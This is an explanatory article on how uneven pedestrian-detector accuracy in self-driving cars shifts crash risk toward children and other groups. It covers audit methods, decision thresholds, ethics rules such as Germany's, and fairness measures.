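# Implicit Harm Allocation: How Uneven AI Capability Shifts Harm Between Groups

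## What it means to allocate harm without a rule

Implicit harm allocation is an uneven spread of harm among groups that results from what a system can and cannot do, rather than from a rule. Most of these systems learn from examples to recognise things such as pedestrians, faces, tumours or spoken words. They rarely do this equally well for every group. Where a failure of recognition can hurt people, the groups for which the system works less well bear more of the risk.

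Pedestrian detection is the clearest case. A detector is the program in a self-driving car that marks where people are in the camera image. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), a test of eight detectors, found that they missed children more often than adults, by about 20 percentage points on average. If nothing else in the car makes up for this, the car will brake late or not at all for children more often than for adults, even if no rule in its code ranks children below adults.

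### From a score to a miss

For each patch of the image, a detector computes a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1, that stands for how likely the patch is to contain a person. Engineers have to choose the decision threshold, which is the confidence score above which the system acts on a detection. If they set it high, the car ignores some real people, and if they set it low, the car brakes for shadows and litter bins. The miss rate is the share of real cases (here, pedestrians) that the system fails to detect, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly reports as cases. With any imperfect detector, changing the threshold to lower one of these rates tends to raise the other.

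Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 adults and 100 children stand at the same distance from the car, and that 90 of the adults and 70 of the children score above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses 10% of the adults and 30% of the children. If an engineer lowers the threshold to 0.3, 95 adults and 85 children score above it, so the miss rates fall to 5% and 15%. The difference between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10, but passengers experience more needless braking. In both cases the threshold is the same for everyone, and the miss rates differ because the detector scores adults better than children. A difference in how well a system performs the same task for two groups is called a capability gap.

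The position of the threshold reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody made that judgement deliberately. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with street scenes. The usual decision rule picks the most probable label, which treats every confusion as equally bad. In the paper's example, a patch of the image has a 60% probability of being street and a 40% probability of being a dog, so the usual rule reports street. If mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the reverse, reporting street has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and reporting a dog has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so a rule that minimises expected loss reports a dog.

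The same reasoning gives a threshold for detecting pedestrians. If M is how bad a miss is and F is how bad a false alarm is, the system should report a person whenever the probability that one is present exceeds F / (F + M). The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad. Chan and colleagues call the default of weighting both errors equally "robotistic" and point out that a developer who keeps it has still chosen weights, and ones few people would defend. When they asked the public to set the weights in an online survey, people who answered as passengers chose differently from people who answered as other road users. That makes sense, since passengers feel the needless braking and pedestrians suffer the misses. The public's weights also led to better recognition of humans than the default did.

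*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) cites a crash involving an Uber vehicle, which it attributes to a low-confidence detection of a pedestrian, and warns that low scores and missed detections could be more common for particular kinds of pedestrian. Missing a pedestrian in one camera frame does not necessarily cause a collision, because the car takes many frames a second and most designs add radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). The risk of injury therefore has to be estimated separately from the error rate.

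### Rules about victims

An explicit rule is an instruction or objective that says how to weigh one group or outcome against another. Public argument about the ethics of self-driving cars has mostly been about such rules. Noah Goodall, in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), describes how the discussion usually opens. A child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, braking alone will not stop the car in time, and the question is whether the car should swerve. This scenario is based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment by the philosopher Philippa Foot in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone steers it towards one person instead.

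The Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used such scenes in a mass survey. Visitors chose between outcomes in crash scenarios that set men against women, children against the elderly, people against animals, and pedestrians who obeyed the signal against those who did not. More than two million people made over 40 million choices. Most wanted the car to save the larger group, and the reported results also showed clear preferences about what sort of person to spare. Some researchers proposed using the totals to program cars. The survey drew heavy criticism, partly because its scenarios set executives against homeless people, a distinction that a car arguably should not make.

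In Germany, by contrast, a government commission of philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates published twenty rules in its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Rule 9 prohibits, in unavoidable accidents, "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". According to Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the German parliament wrote this part of the rule into law in 2021: where harm to human life is unavoidable, the car's accident-avoidance system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics. Kirchmair also notes that the rule contradicts what the Moral Machine's respondents said they wanted. Even so, the staged dilemma had framed the discussion. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, the Technical University of Munich's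 interview with a member of the commission, the interviewer begins by asking whether the car should hit a child or an older person.

Suppose a car complies with rule 9 to the letter. Its planning software, which chooses speed and path, receives a list of objects marked "person", with no age attached, so it could not favour adults even if its makers wanted it to. But the detector has already left some of the children off the list, so the software never weighs their lives against anyone else's. As a result, the car hits children more often even though it treats everyone on the list alike.

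The reasoning of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving is hard to reconcile with this result. The commission held that manufacturers might be justified in programming cars to minimise the number of victims if the programming "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". It reasoned that nobody knows before a crash who the victim will be, so everyone has reason to accept a policy that lowers the risk for all. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom no one can identify in advance. A capability gap weakens that argument because we can predict, at least statistically, which group will make up more than its share of the victims. Children might still be safer around a car with such a gap than around human drivers. The car could then satisfy rule 2, which requires less overall harm than human driving produces, without having reduced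 the risk to everyone in equal measure.

Rule 5 comes closer to the problem, since it asks manufacturers to design cars that pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Chan and colleagues object that "as little as possible" overlooks a tradeoff, because a car that never failed to detect a person would brake so often that nobody would use it. They add that neither the German commission nor the later European and international guidelines they checked explicitly mention the choice of decision rule.

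### Tradeoffs outside the staged dilemma

A staged dilemma assumes that the car can identify who is in front of it. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, lists three conditions for such a dilemma: a collision is unavoidable, the car can still control who suffers it, and the outcome of each option is certain. He doubts that the first two often occur together. If the car is slow enough to have that control, the passenger will probably survive hitting a wall, so the harms are no longer comparable. If it is fast enough to kill the passenger, it may no longer be able to control who is harmed.

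Himmelreich looks at crosswalks, left turns and busy junctions. A human driver who approaches a crosswalk with a poor view slows down by feel, and how that one person does it has little effect on any group's death rate. A self-driving car needs a specific instruction or a trained behaviour, and every car with the same software then behaves the same way at every crosswalk, so the approach speed becomes a policy. If a slightly faster approach added one chance in a million of hitting somebody (an invented figure), about a hundred more people would be hit over a hundred million crossings, in exchange for smoother traffic. Himmelreich was writing about driving style, but the same is true of detection. If a detector is bad at noticing children, every car in the fleet has that weakness.

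Training data raises the matter at an earlier stage. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends (2020) note that programmers give a machine-learning system examples to extrapolate from, rather than writing out its behaviour step by step. They imagine two programmers on one team. One wants unavoidable accidents to make up half the training data, so that the car will do the right thing when one happens. The other wants none, because accidents are rare and the extra examples could make the car worse at ordinary driving, perhaps even causing more accidents. If the team leaves them out, the car will still do something in an unavoidable accident, but nobody will have chosen what. It might steer into five people to avoid one. Basl and Behrends argue that a team committed to saving the most lives could accept even that, if the same training prevented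 more deaths elsewhere.

Their example concerns accident scenes, and extending it to pedestrians takes a short inference. A team that decides how many street images to collect, from which districts and at what hours, also decides roughly how many children the detector will learn from, possibly without ever discussing children. Their argument also gives reason to doubt easy fixes, because what a team adds for one situation can make results worse in another.

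*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) moves the trolley dilemma from the single crash to casualty statistics. A bull bar, a rigid frame on the front of a car, protects the vehicle but makes an impact worse for a pedestrian. It may be impossible to say whether the bar made the difference in any one crash, but over many thousands of crashes, casualties shift from one kind of road user to another. Software involves many similar choices. A car that keeps slightly further from lorries on one side drives slightly closer to cyclists on the other, though no single manoeuvre looks like a decision about who gets hurt. This "statistical trolley" is probably the best model for a capability gap, which is also invisible in the individual case. After a car hits a child, nobody can tell from that crash alone whether the detector would have found an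 adult in the same spot.

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) rejects four arguments for dismissing the staged cases, including the claim that they will never happen. Himmelreich does not argue from rarity either, since even rare cases occur over enough driving. He grants trolley cases a place in the 2018 paper, but is blunter in *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, written for a general audience: "Extreme situations are a distraction." Kirchmair thinks the law must settle the dilemmas regardless. The dispute matters less for capability gaps than it seems, because whatever one concludes about the tunnel, somebody has to set the detector's threshold before the detector can run, and the detector has to run before the car can face any dilemma.

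### Failing to see, and seeing but treating worse

A capability gap is easy to confuse with a learned preference, which is a model's tendency to treat people differently after it has recognised them. Himmelreich warns against teaching a car when to yield by having it copy human drivers, because human yielding is biased. He cites studies that found discrimination by age, race and income. A car that copied those habits could detect every pedestrian perfectly and still stop less readily for some of them. No one would have written a rule in that case either, so an investigator cannot tell from the absence of a rule whether a capability gap or a learned preference caused the harm.

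A capability gap makes the detector miss a person, or report them too late or with too low a score, while a learned preference makes the car respond worse to some people even when it detects them correctly. An investigator can tell the two apart by giving the planning software a perfect list of pedestrians in simulation and leaving the rest of each scene unchanged. If the disparity disappears, the detector was the source, and if it persists, a later stage of the software is responding to people differently. One car can have both problems, and fixing the detector won't remove a learned preference in how the car yields.

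Some cases fall between the categories. Under US law, damages for a death depend partly on the income the victim's dependants lose, so a manufacturer that wants to hold its liability steady has a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones. If engineers set the caution level by district, they have written an explicit rule, although it mentions places rather than groups of people. If they train the car to minimise expected payouts and it learns the same behaviour, that looks more like a learned preference, although somebody wrote down the objective that produced it.

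### Whether "allocation" is the right word

There is a serious objection to the word "allocate", which means to hand something out. When a hospital allocates beds, one can ask who decided and on what grounds. Nobody handed risk to children. They are small and harder to spot, for human drivers too, and no one says the human eye allocates harm. An engineer who trained a detector on the data available, checked its overall accuracy and released it made no decision about children. Calling the outcome an allocation implies that someone decided it and is to blame, before anyone has shown that such a person exists.

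The objection is right about an engineer who does not know about the gap, but it is much weaker once somebody has measured it. Suppose the developer learns that its detector misses 10% of adults and 30% of children. It can collect more images of children, lower the threshold, make the car slow down near schools, delay the release, or ship the car unchanged. Every option except the last requires more money or time, or makes the ride less comfortable. A developer that ships the car unchanged has therefore chosen to accept the extra risk to children in return for what it saves. Basl and Behrends' programmers are in the same position, because they knew they were leaving the car's behavior in an accident undecided.

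The German rules support the same conclusion. Rule 11 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring the systems they have delivered and to improve them where that is technologically possible and reasonable. The word "reasonable" means that a developer can be right to accept a gap, for instance if every available repair would cause more deaths. A developer who accepts a gap is answerable for it, but moral theories of unintended discrimination disagree about whether accepting it also makes the gap wrongful.

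A developer that never checked whether its detector misses children more often than adults has not, strictly speaking, accepted that difference, so the complaint against it has to be that it should have checked. This complaint has grown stronger since 2019, when *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* reported that state-of-the-art detectors did clearly worse on children. A developer may well have built a better detector since then, but it cannot know that without separate miss rates for children and adults.

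## Running a detection audit: the pedestrian studies

To get separate miss rates for children and adults, a developer runs a detection-disparity audit, a test that compares a system's error rates across labelled groups. The auditor picks a set of street images, labels the people in them by group, runs the detector, and counts how many people in each group it misses. A choice at any of these steps can create a gap, hide one or reverse it. Such choices have affected the results for skin tone in published audits of pedestrian detectors, where the reported gap has gone from large to almost nothing. The gap between children and adults has been much more stable.

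### Choosing the images

Most auditors use public collections of street images in which someone has already drawn a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each person. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, used BDD100K, a set of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. *Bias Behind the Wheel* combined BDD100K with two European sets, CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, for a total of 8,311 images.

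Children are scarce in these collections. Of the 20,115 people with an age label in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, 591 (about 3%) were children. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, which used urban photographs rather than driving scenes, children were 7% of 589 people. One reason is that children are in school for much of the day, so a camera car passes few of them on a weekday. Splitting such a small group further leaves few children in each subgroup. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, every miss rate for children in rainy weather is a multiple of 5%, as expected if the rainy images contained about twenty children.

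Auditors then discard people who are too small or too hidden to label. *Bias Behind the Wheel* kept people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. Wilson and colleagues kept only boxes with an area of at least 10,000 pixels, about the size of a box 60 pixels wide and 170 tall. These filters make the labels more trustworthy, but they remove distant pedestrians, who are among the hardest to detect. Skin-tone audits are affected most, because nobody can reliably judge the skin tone of a figure 40 pixels tall.

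### Labelling people and checking the labels

Wilson and colleagues first planned to label everyone in BDD100K. They gave up when they found that annotators often contradicted their own earlier labels for the same picture, mainly because so many of the pictures were tiny. The size limit left 487 people in the validation set (images held back for testing) and 4,979 in the training set. The researchers labelled the people in the validation set themselves and had workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, label those in the training set.

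Three workers looked at each person and chose between lighter skin, darker skin, impossible to tell, and not a person. "Lighter" meant types 1 to 3 on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical scale of how readily skin burns, and "darker" meant types 4 to 6. A label counted if at least two workers agreed on it. This gave 2,724 people labeled lighter-skinned and 789 labeled darker-skinned.

As a check, Wilson and colleagues compared the share of people placed in the darker group, which was 22% in the workers' labels and 20.5% in the researchers'. The similarity is weak evidence of accuracy, because the two sets of labels covered different people and errors in opposite directions would cancel out.

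It is better to have two annotators label the same people independently and see how often they agree. They will agree on some by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. If p is the share of people on whom they agree and c is the share on whom they would agree by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The correction matters a lot when one group is rare. Two annotators who each called a random 3% of pedestrians children would agree about 94% of the time. If two real annotators used that label equally often and agreed on 95%, their kappa would be only about 0.14.

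The two annotators for *Bias Behind the Wheel* reached kappas of 0.83 to 0.93 for age and 0.80 to 0.87 for gender, depending on the image set, and a third person settled their disagreements. They therefore identified children consistently, although both could have mistaken a short adult in a hooded coat for a child. The labels record only how a person looks in a photograph. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, whose author did all the labelling, acknowledges that nobody can observe gender this way.

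### Matching boxes to people

The detector outputs predicted boxes, each with a confidence score, and the auditor needs a rule for when a predicted box counts as finding a person. The standard measure is intersection over union, the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

Suppose a person's true box is 50 pixels wide and 150 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 40 × 150 = 6,000 pixels and together cover 7,500 + 7,500 − 6,000 = 9,000, so the overlap is 6,000 / 9,000, or about 0.67. This counts as a detection under the usual minimum of 0.5, but under a stricter minimum of 0.75 it counts as both a missed person and a false alarm.

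In a crowd, one box may overlap several people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to handle this. The program goes through the boxes from highest to lowest confidence score and matches each to the person it overlaps most, provided the overlap is at least 0.5. Further boxes on the same person count as false alarms. People left without a match are misses, which the auditor counts separately for each group. False alarms are harder to assign to a group, because the box may be around an object such as a litter bin, which has no age or skin tone, so pedestrian audits mostly compare miss rates.

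### A skin-tone gap that depended on the overlap rule

Wilson and colleagues applied both overlap rules and got very different results. They tested eight versions of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, trained on MS COCO, a general collection of photographs. They scored the detectors by average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses people or reports people who are not there. With a minimum overlap of 0.75, the average score was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. With a minimum of 0.5, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people.

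A box that is 10 pixels off is usually accurate enough for deciding whether to brake. Accuracy matters more when the software uses the box to work out where a person is and which way they are moving. The gap at the strict overlap threshold could therefore have some effect on safety, but it does not show that the detectors failed to detect darker-skinned people.

The strict rule is also sensitive to differences in labelling between datasets. In MS COCO, a person's box generally leaves out their umbrella or suitcase, while BDD100K's boxes often include it. A detector trained on MS COCO may therefore draw boxes that are too small by BDD100K's standard. If the darker-skinned people in a few hundred images happened to carry more luggage, the detector's score on them would fall for that reason alone.

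An auditor also has to check for confounders, meaning other differences between the groups that could produce the gap. Wilson and colleagues considered two. The first was that darker-skinned people in these images might more often have stood in crowds, partly hidden by others. When the researchers removed everyone who was partly hidden, the gap at the strict overlap remained, with scores of 74.6 for lighter-skinned people and 62.1 for darker-skinned people. The second was that darker-skinned people might have appeared more often at night. In daytime images alone, a detector trained on BDD100K still scored lower on darker-skinned people (58.4, compared with 63.9 for lighter-skinned people). At night it scored higher on darker-skinned people, but the night images contained only 15 of them.

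The main weakness was the small number of people in the validation set, 387 with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on 100 people could be wrong by as much as 17 points, and that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

Wilson and colleagues also had a larger sample, because the eight detectors had never seen BDD100K's training images and could be tested on them. On the 3,513 people labelled there, the gap at the strict overlap vanished, with scores of 62.0 for lighter skin and 62.2 for darker skin. At the loose overlap, the detectors did slightly better on darker-skinned people, scoring 93.2 against 90.7. Wilson and colleagues report this in an appendix, where they acknowledge that the original gap may have been a sampling error. When they removed partly hidden people from the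 larger sample, a gap of 3.5 points reappeared at the strict overlap. But they thought of separating out these people only after the larger sample gave an unexpected result, so this check is weaker evidence than one planned in advance. The paper is important as an early model of how to run such an audit, but its evidence for a skin-tone gap is thin.

### Children, women and the dark

*Bias Behind the Wheel* tested four pedestrian detectors and four general-purpose detectors, which also look for things like cars and traffic lights. It compared their miss rates at the 0.5 overlap threshold. The averages across all eight were as follows.

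| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 43.89% | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Male | 20.32% | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Female | 21.52% | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Lighter skin | 30.15% | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Darker skin | 29.71% | 27.16% | 44.01% |

The age gap is by far the largest, and it appears across detectors and image sets. Eight detectors were tested on four image sets, counting the day and night images of EuroCity Persons separately. Children had the higher miss rate in all 32 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 30. Children also had the higher miss rate with all 24 of the best-performing older detectors in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*.

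A more accurate detector can still have a large gap between groups. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Faster R-CNN missed 5% of adults and 26% of children. It still detected far more children than PRNet, a detector built for pedestrians, which missed 61% of them. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, the most accurate detector missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it found more children than the second most accurate detector did.

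Size probably explains part of the gap. Children have smaller boxes than adults, and in *Bias Behind the Wheel* the people the detectors missed also tended to have small boxes. These two patterns don't show how much of the gap is due to size. To measure that, an auditor would have to compare children with adults who appear equally tall in the image. This comparison would help find the cause, but it would be the wrong way to judge who is at risk, because children on a real street are small, and correcting for their size would remove part of the danger the audit is supposed to measure.

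The gender gap was 1.19 points overall, which was not statistically significant, but it grew from 0.09 points by day to 3.37 at night. All eight detectors missed women more often than men at night, six of them by a statistically significant margin. An auditor with only daytime images would have concluded that the detectors treated men and women alike. *Bias Behind the Wheel* found that low image contrast also widened the gender gap.

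Averaged across the eight detectors, the skin-tone gap was 0.44 points, with slightly more misses among lighter-skinned people, but the direction of the gap varied by detector. All four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, while three of the four built for pedestrians missed darker-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. Whether a car detects a pedestrian depends on the detector it uses, so the average is little help in judging any one of them.

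### The skin-tone result that changed

The first version of *Bias Behind the Wheel*, titled *Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street* (2023), reported a miss rate 7.52 points higher for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people. A King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), announced the figure, and the press repeated it. The release attributed the gap to training images that show more people with light skin, and said the gap grew in poor light. In the revised version, the overall gap is 0.44 points in the other direction, and at night the detectors miss lighter-skinned people more often. The revised paper does not explain the change, and the release carries no correction.

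Comparing the tables in the two versions shows where the change happened. Both give miss rates by skin tone for images without rain.

| Detector | First version, lighter | First version, darker | Revised, lighter | Revised, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Average of the other six | 32.2% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 33.3% |

Results for six of the eight detectors barely changed between versions. For YOLOX and RetinaNet, the miss rate among darker-skinned people dropped from about a third to under 4%. Replacing only these two detectors' figures in the first version's table cuts the average gap from 7.4 points to 0.5, so they account for nearly all of the change. New images or skin-tone labels are unlikely to be the reason, since they should have affected the other six detectors too. More likely, the researchers ran YOLOX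 and RetinaNet with different settings the second time or fixed a mistake in how they had scored the output. YOLOX's miss rate for adults also fell, from 28% to 10%.

The first version treated the pattern as a weakness of one-stage detectors, such as YOLOX and RetinaNet, which locate and classify objects in a single pass. But while YOLOX supposedly missed a third of the darker-skinned people, Faster R-CNN missed only 3% of the same people. When one detector has a 27-point gap and another has almost none on the same images, the auditor should check the code before looking for a deeper explanation.

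The revised result agrees with the older evidence, but the two are not independent. *Bias Behind the Wheel* used existing skin-tone labels for BDD100K, and its counts of 2,724 and 789 exactly match those that Wilson and colleagues obtained from Mechanical Turk workers. Any mistakes the workers made are therefore in both results. The paper also used the loose overlap, at which Wilson and colleagues had found almost no gap in their validation images and a small advantage for darker-skinned people in these same training images.

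Other papers have repeated the earlier claims. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, cite the first version for its finding on skin tone. Khoshkdahan and colleagues credit Wilson and colleagues with finding 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. Wilson and colleagues do report a gap of 2.8 points, but it covers day and night together, and the darker-skinned group did better at night.

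Pathiraja and colleagues also ran their own tests, which show how much the choice of images can matter. They tested DETR, a newer type of detector, on FACET, a collection of 32,000 images designed for fairness tests. On the full collection, DETR did best on people with the lightest skin and worst on people with the darkest. The researchers then kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, so that they could assign false alarms to a group. On this subset, the same detector with the same labelling scheme did better on darker-skinned people by every measure except confidence in correct detections. They suspect that the mix of people within an image affects how the detector distributes its boxes and confidence among them.

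To hold everything else constant, the researchers used Carla, a driving simulator, and filled a virtual town with one type of pedestrian at a time. Skin tone and gender made little difference to detection in the simulation, but DETR detected small bodies less well. The skin-tone test was narrow because it used only one figure for each skin tone, and clothing covered everything except the face and hands.

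Together, these audits do not establish a consistent skin-tone gap in how often detectors miss nearby, clearly visible pedestrians. They cannot show whether there is a gap for distant pedestrians, whose skin tone the annotators could not label.

### Pose and partly hidden people

An audit can sort people by posture instead of demographic group, as Khoshkdahan and colleagues did. They used a version of EuroCity Persons in which annotators had marked 17 points on each body, such as the knees and elbows, and noted which way the person was facing. A program could then work out the posture labels from these annotations. For example, it counted a person's legs as apart if a knee was bent by more than 12 degrees. This let them label 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, almost ten times as many as *Bias Behind the Wheel* had labelled by age.

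Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors, including recent ones from the YOLO family, and reported averages at a decision threshold of 0.25. The miss rate for people seen from the side was 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind, and 3.0 points higher than for people facing the camera. Someone seen from the side is often crossing the road in front of the car, so the detectors did worst on the people most likely to be in its path. People standing with their legs together, many of whom were probably still and perhaps waiting at the kerb, had a miss rate 6.8 points higher than people with their legs apart or their knees bent. The study measured each feature separately, so its figures do not give the miss rate for someone who is both mid-stride and side-on to the car.

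The miss rate was 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for people with bent arms, even though straight arms were three times as common in the images. So a detector can do worse on a group even when that group is not rare in the test images.

Hidden body parts affected the miss rate more than posture did. When a hip, knee or ankle was out of sight, the miss rate rose by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 points for the arms and shoulders and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose. The typical case is a person behind a parked car, with only the head and upper body showing. *Bias Behind the Wheel* left most such people out of its audits by age and gender, because it kept only pedestrians with little or nothing in front of them.

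Because a person's size in the image affects detection, Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the people taller than 110 pixels. Every gap stayed in the same direction, and the average gaps for leg position, arm position and viewing angle changed by less than 1.5 points. Differences in pixel height therefore do not explain the effects of posture.

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* suggested that children might be harder to detect partly because they run, play and bend down. In the larger sample, bent knees and open legs made people easier to detect. That counts against running as an explanation, but it is little evidence either way about crouching, and the sample was not divided by age.

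### From single frames to deployed cars

These audits all tested research detectors on one camera image at a time, not commercial self-driving systems. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers behind *Bias Behind the Wheel*, argued in the release from King's College London that the findings apply to commercial systems too. Carmakers do not publish the details of their detectors, but Zhang said they usually build on the same open-source systems and so must have the same problems.

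This makes it plausible that commercial detectors also have trouble with small figures, but it doesn't show how large their gaps are. Companies retrain open-source detectors on their own images, which can change the gaps considerably. Khoshkdahan and colleagues gave one YOLO detector extra training on pedestrian images. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap between leg positions then fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, while the gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points.

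The threshold is also unknown. In the same study, ALFNet, a detector built for pedestrians, missed 7% of people when every box counted and 61% when only boxes with a score of at least 0.75 counted. A published miss rate therefore applies to only one threshold, and a carmaker may use a different one.

A moving car also gets more than one chance to see each person. As a simplification, suppose a detector misses 44% of children and 24% of adults in any single frame, and that each frame is an independent attempt. It would then miss the same child in five frames in a row 1.6% of the time, and the same adult 0.08% of the time. It would see almost everyone in time, but would still be about twenty times as likely to miss the child. Real frames are not independent, because a detector that misses a child in a dark coat against a dark hedge may well miss the child again for the same reason a tenth of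 a second later. Audits of single images cannot show how often that happens.

Simulator results from Pathiraja and colleagues suggest that distance matters too. The gap between small and large bodies disappeared for pedestrians close to the car but remained for those far away. The remaining gap is a bigger problem for a fast car, which has to detect a child from far away, than for a slow car, which can stop within a few metres.

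The gaps that appear in the dark could be smaller for cars that also have lidar, which supplies its own light. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* cautions that lidar software also learns from datasets, which may contain too few children as well. To find out, an auditor would have to test the complete system and record whether the car detected each person early enough to stop.

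An audit like these should also cover people they did not label, including wheelchair users. *Bias Behind the Wheel* used only traits that annotators could recognise in driving images, and lists disability among those that still need labels. The posture results give some reason for concern, because a person in a wheelchair is lower than a standing adult and the chair may hide part of the legs, the body parts whose absence hurt detection most. But a wheelchair also has a distinctive shape that a detector could learn to recognise, so the miss rate for wheelchair users could be higher or lower than these results suggest. Measuring it would require images with wheelchair users labelled.

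## Choosing the measure, the threshold and the sample size

A detection audit produces two miss rates, for instance one for children and one for adults, and both depend on the decision threshold. The auditor still has to choose how to express the gap between them and work out whether it could be due to chance. Two audits of the same detector can reach opposite conclusions if they differ on any of these points.

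### Four measures of one gap

Let c be the share of children a detector misses and a the share of adults it misses. The miss-rate difference is c − a, in percentage points. Researchers usually call it the equal opportunity difference, after a criterion from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). The criterion requires a system to recognise real cases equally often in every group. The sign convention varies between papers. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a negative value means that detection is worse for children, while in the posture study by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, a positive value means that it is worse for the rarer group.

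The miss-rate ratio is c / a. The detection-rate ratio is (1 − c) / (1 − a), and *RESFL* (2025) uses it for person detection. Auditors often apply the four-fifths rule to it, a US rule of thumb for hiring that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The fourth measure, Cohen's h, is 2 arcsin √c − 2 arcsin √a, with the angles in radians.

Choosing between the difference and the ratio of two miss rates means making an assumption about which gaps are equally bad. The difference between 1% and 2% is the same as between 50% and 51%, but the first gap is a doubling of risk and the second is almost nothing as a ratio. The difference is useful for estimating how many extra people a detector will miss, because multiplying it by the number of encounters gives that figure. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) prefers the ratio because it distinguishes gaps like these, and points out that a shrinking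 difference can hide a growing ratio. Suppose an upgrade cuts the miss rate from 5% to 1% for adults and from 25% to 15% for children. The difference falls from 20 points to 14, but the ratio rises from 5 to 15. Children are safer than before, though adults gained proportionally more.

Ratios become unstable when both rates are tiny, since one or two extra misses can double the ratio. Than therefore sets a minimum value for the denominator. Ratios also depend on whether the auditor counts failures or successes. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) gives an example from Brazil, where poor women were over 20 times as likely as rich women to give birth without a skilled attendant, but rich women were only 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have one.

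The same thing happens with detectors. If a detector misses 0.1% of adults and 1% of children, the miss-rate ratio is 10 but the detection-rate ratio is 0.99. The four-fifths rule is a poor safety check for a good detector, because any detector that finds at least 80% of children passes it, however few adults it misses.

Cohen's h has the same size whether it compares miss rates or detection rates, and it gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100%. For example, it is about 0.08 for miss rates of 5% and 7%, but 0.04 for 50% and 52%. Its drawback is that readers can't convert an h of 0.08 into a number of people without the original rates.

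### Cascade R-CNN and MGAN

Two of the detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the general-purpose Cascade R-CNN and the pedestrian-specific MGAN, show how all four measures can mislead at once.

| | Cascade R-CNN | MGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Adults missed | 5.12% | 33.58% |
| Children missed | 26.57% | 46.53% |
| Miss-rate difference | 21.4 points | 13.0 points |
| Miss-rate ratio | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Detection-rate ratio | 0.774 | 0.805 |
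| Cohen's h | 0.63 | 0.27 |

MGAN has the smaller gap by every measure, and it passes the four-fifths rule while Cascade R-CNN fails. Yet MGAN misses about 47 of every 100 children and about 34 of every 100 adults, while Cascade R-CNN misses about 27 children and about 5 adults. Choosing MGAN for its smaller gap would be a case of levelling down, because a carmaker that did so would put both groups at greater risk.

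MGAN has a lower ratio of child to adult miss rates than Cascade R-CNN partly because it misses more adults. It misses 33.58% of them, so its ratio could not exceed 3.0 even if it missed every child, and could not have reached Cascade R-CNN's. Houweling and colleagues found such ceilings in health statistics, and wrote that low ratios at high overall rates are "a *necessity*, not an accomplishment". When comparing two populations, they advise checking whether the one with the smaller inequality could have reached the larger inequality.

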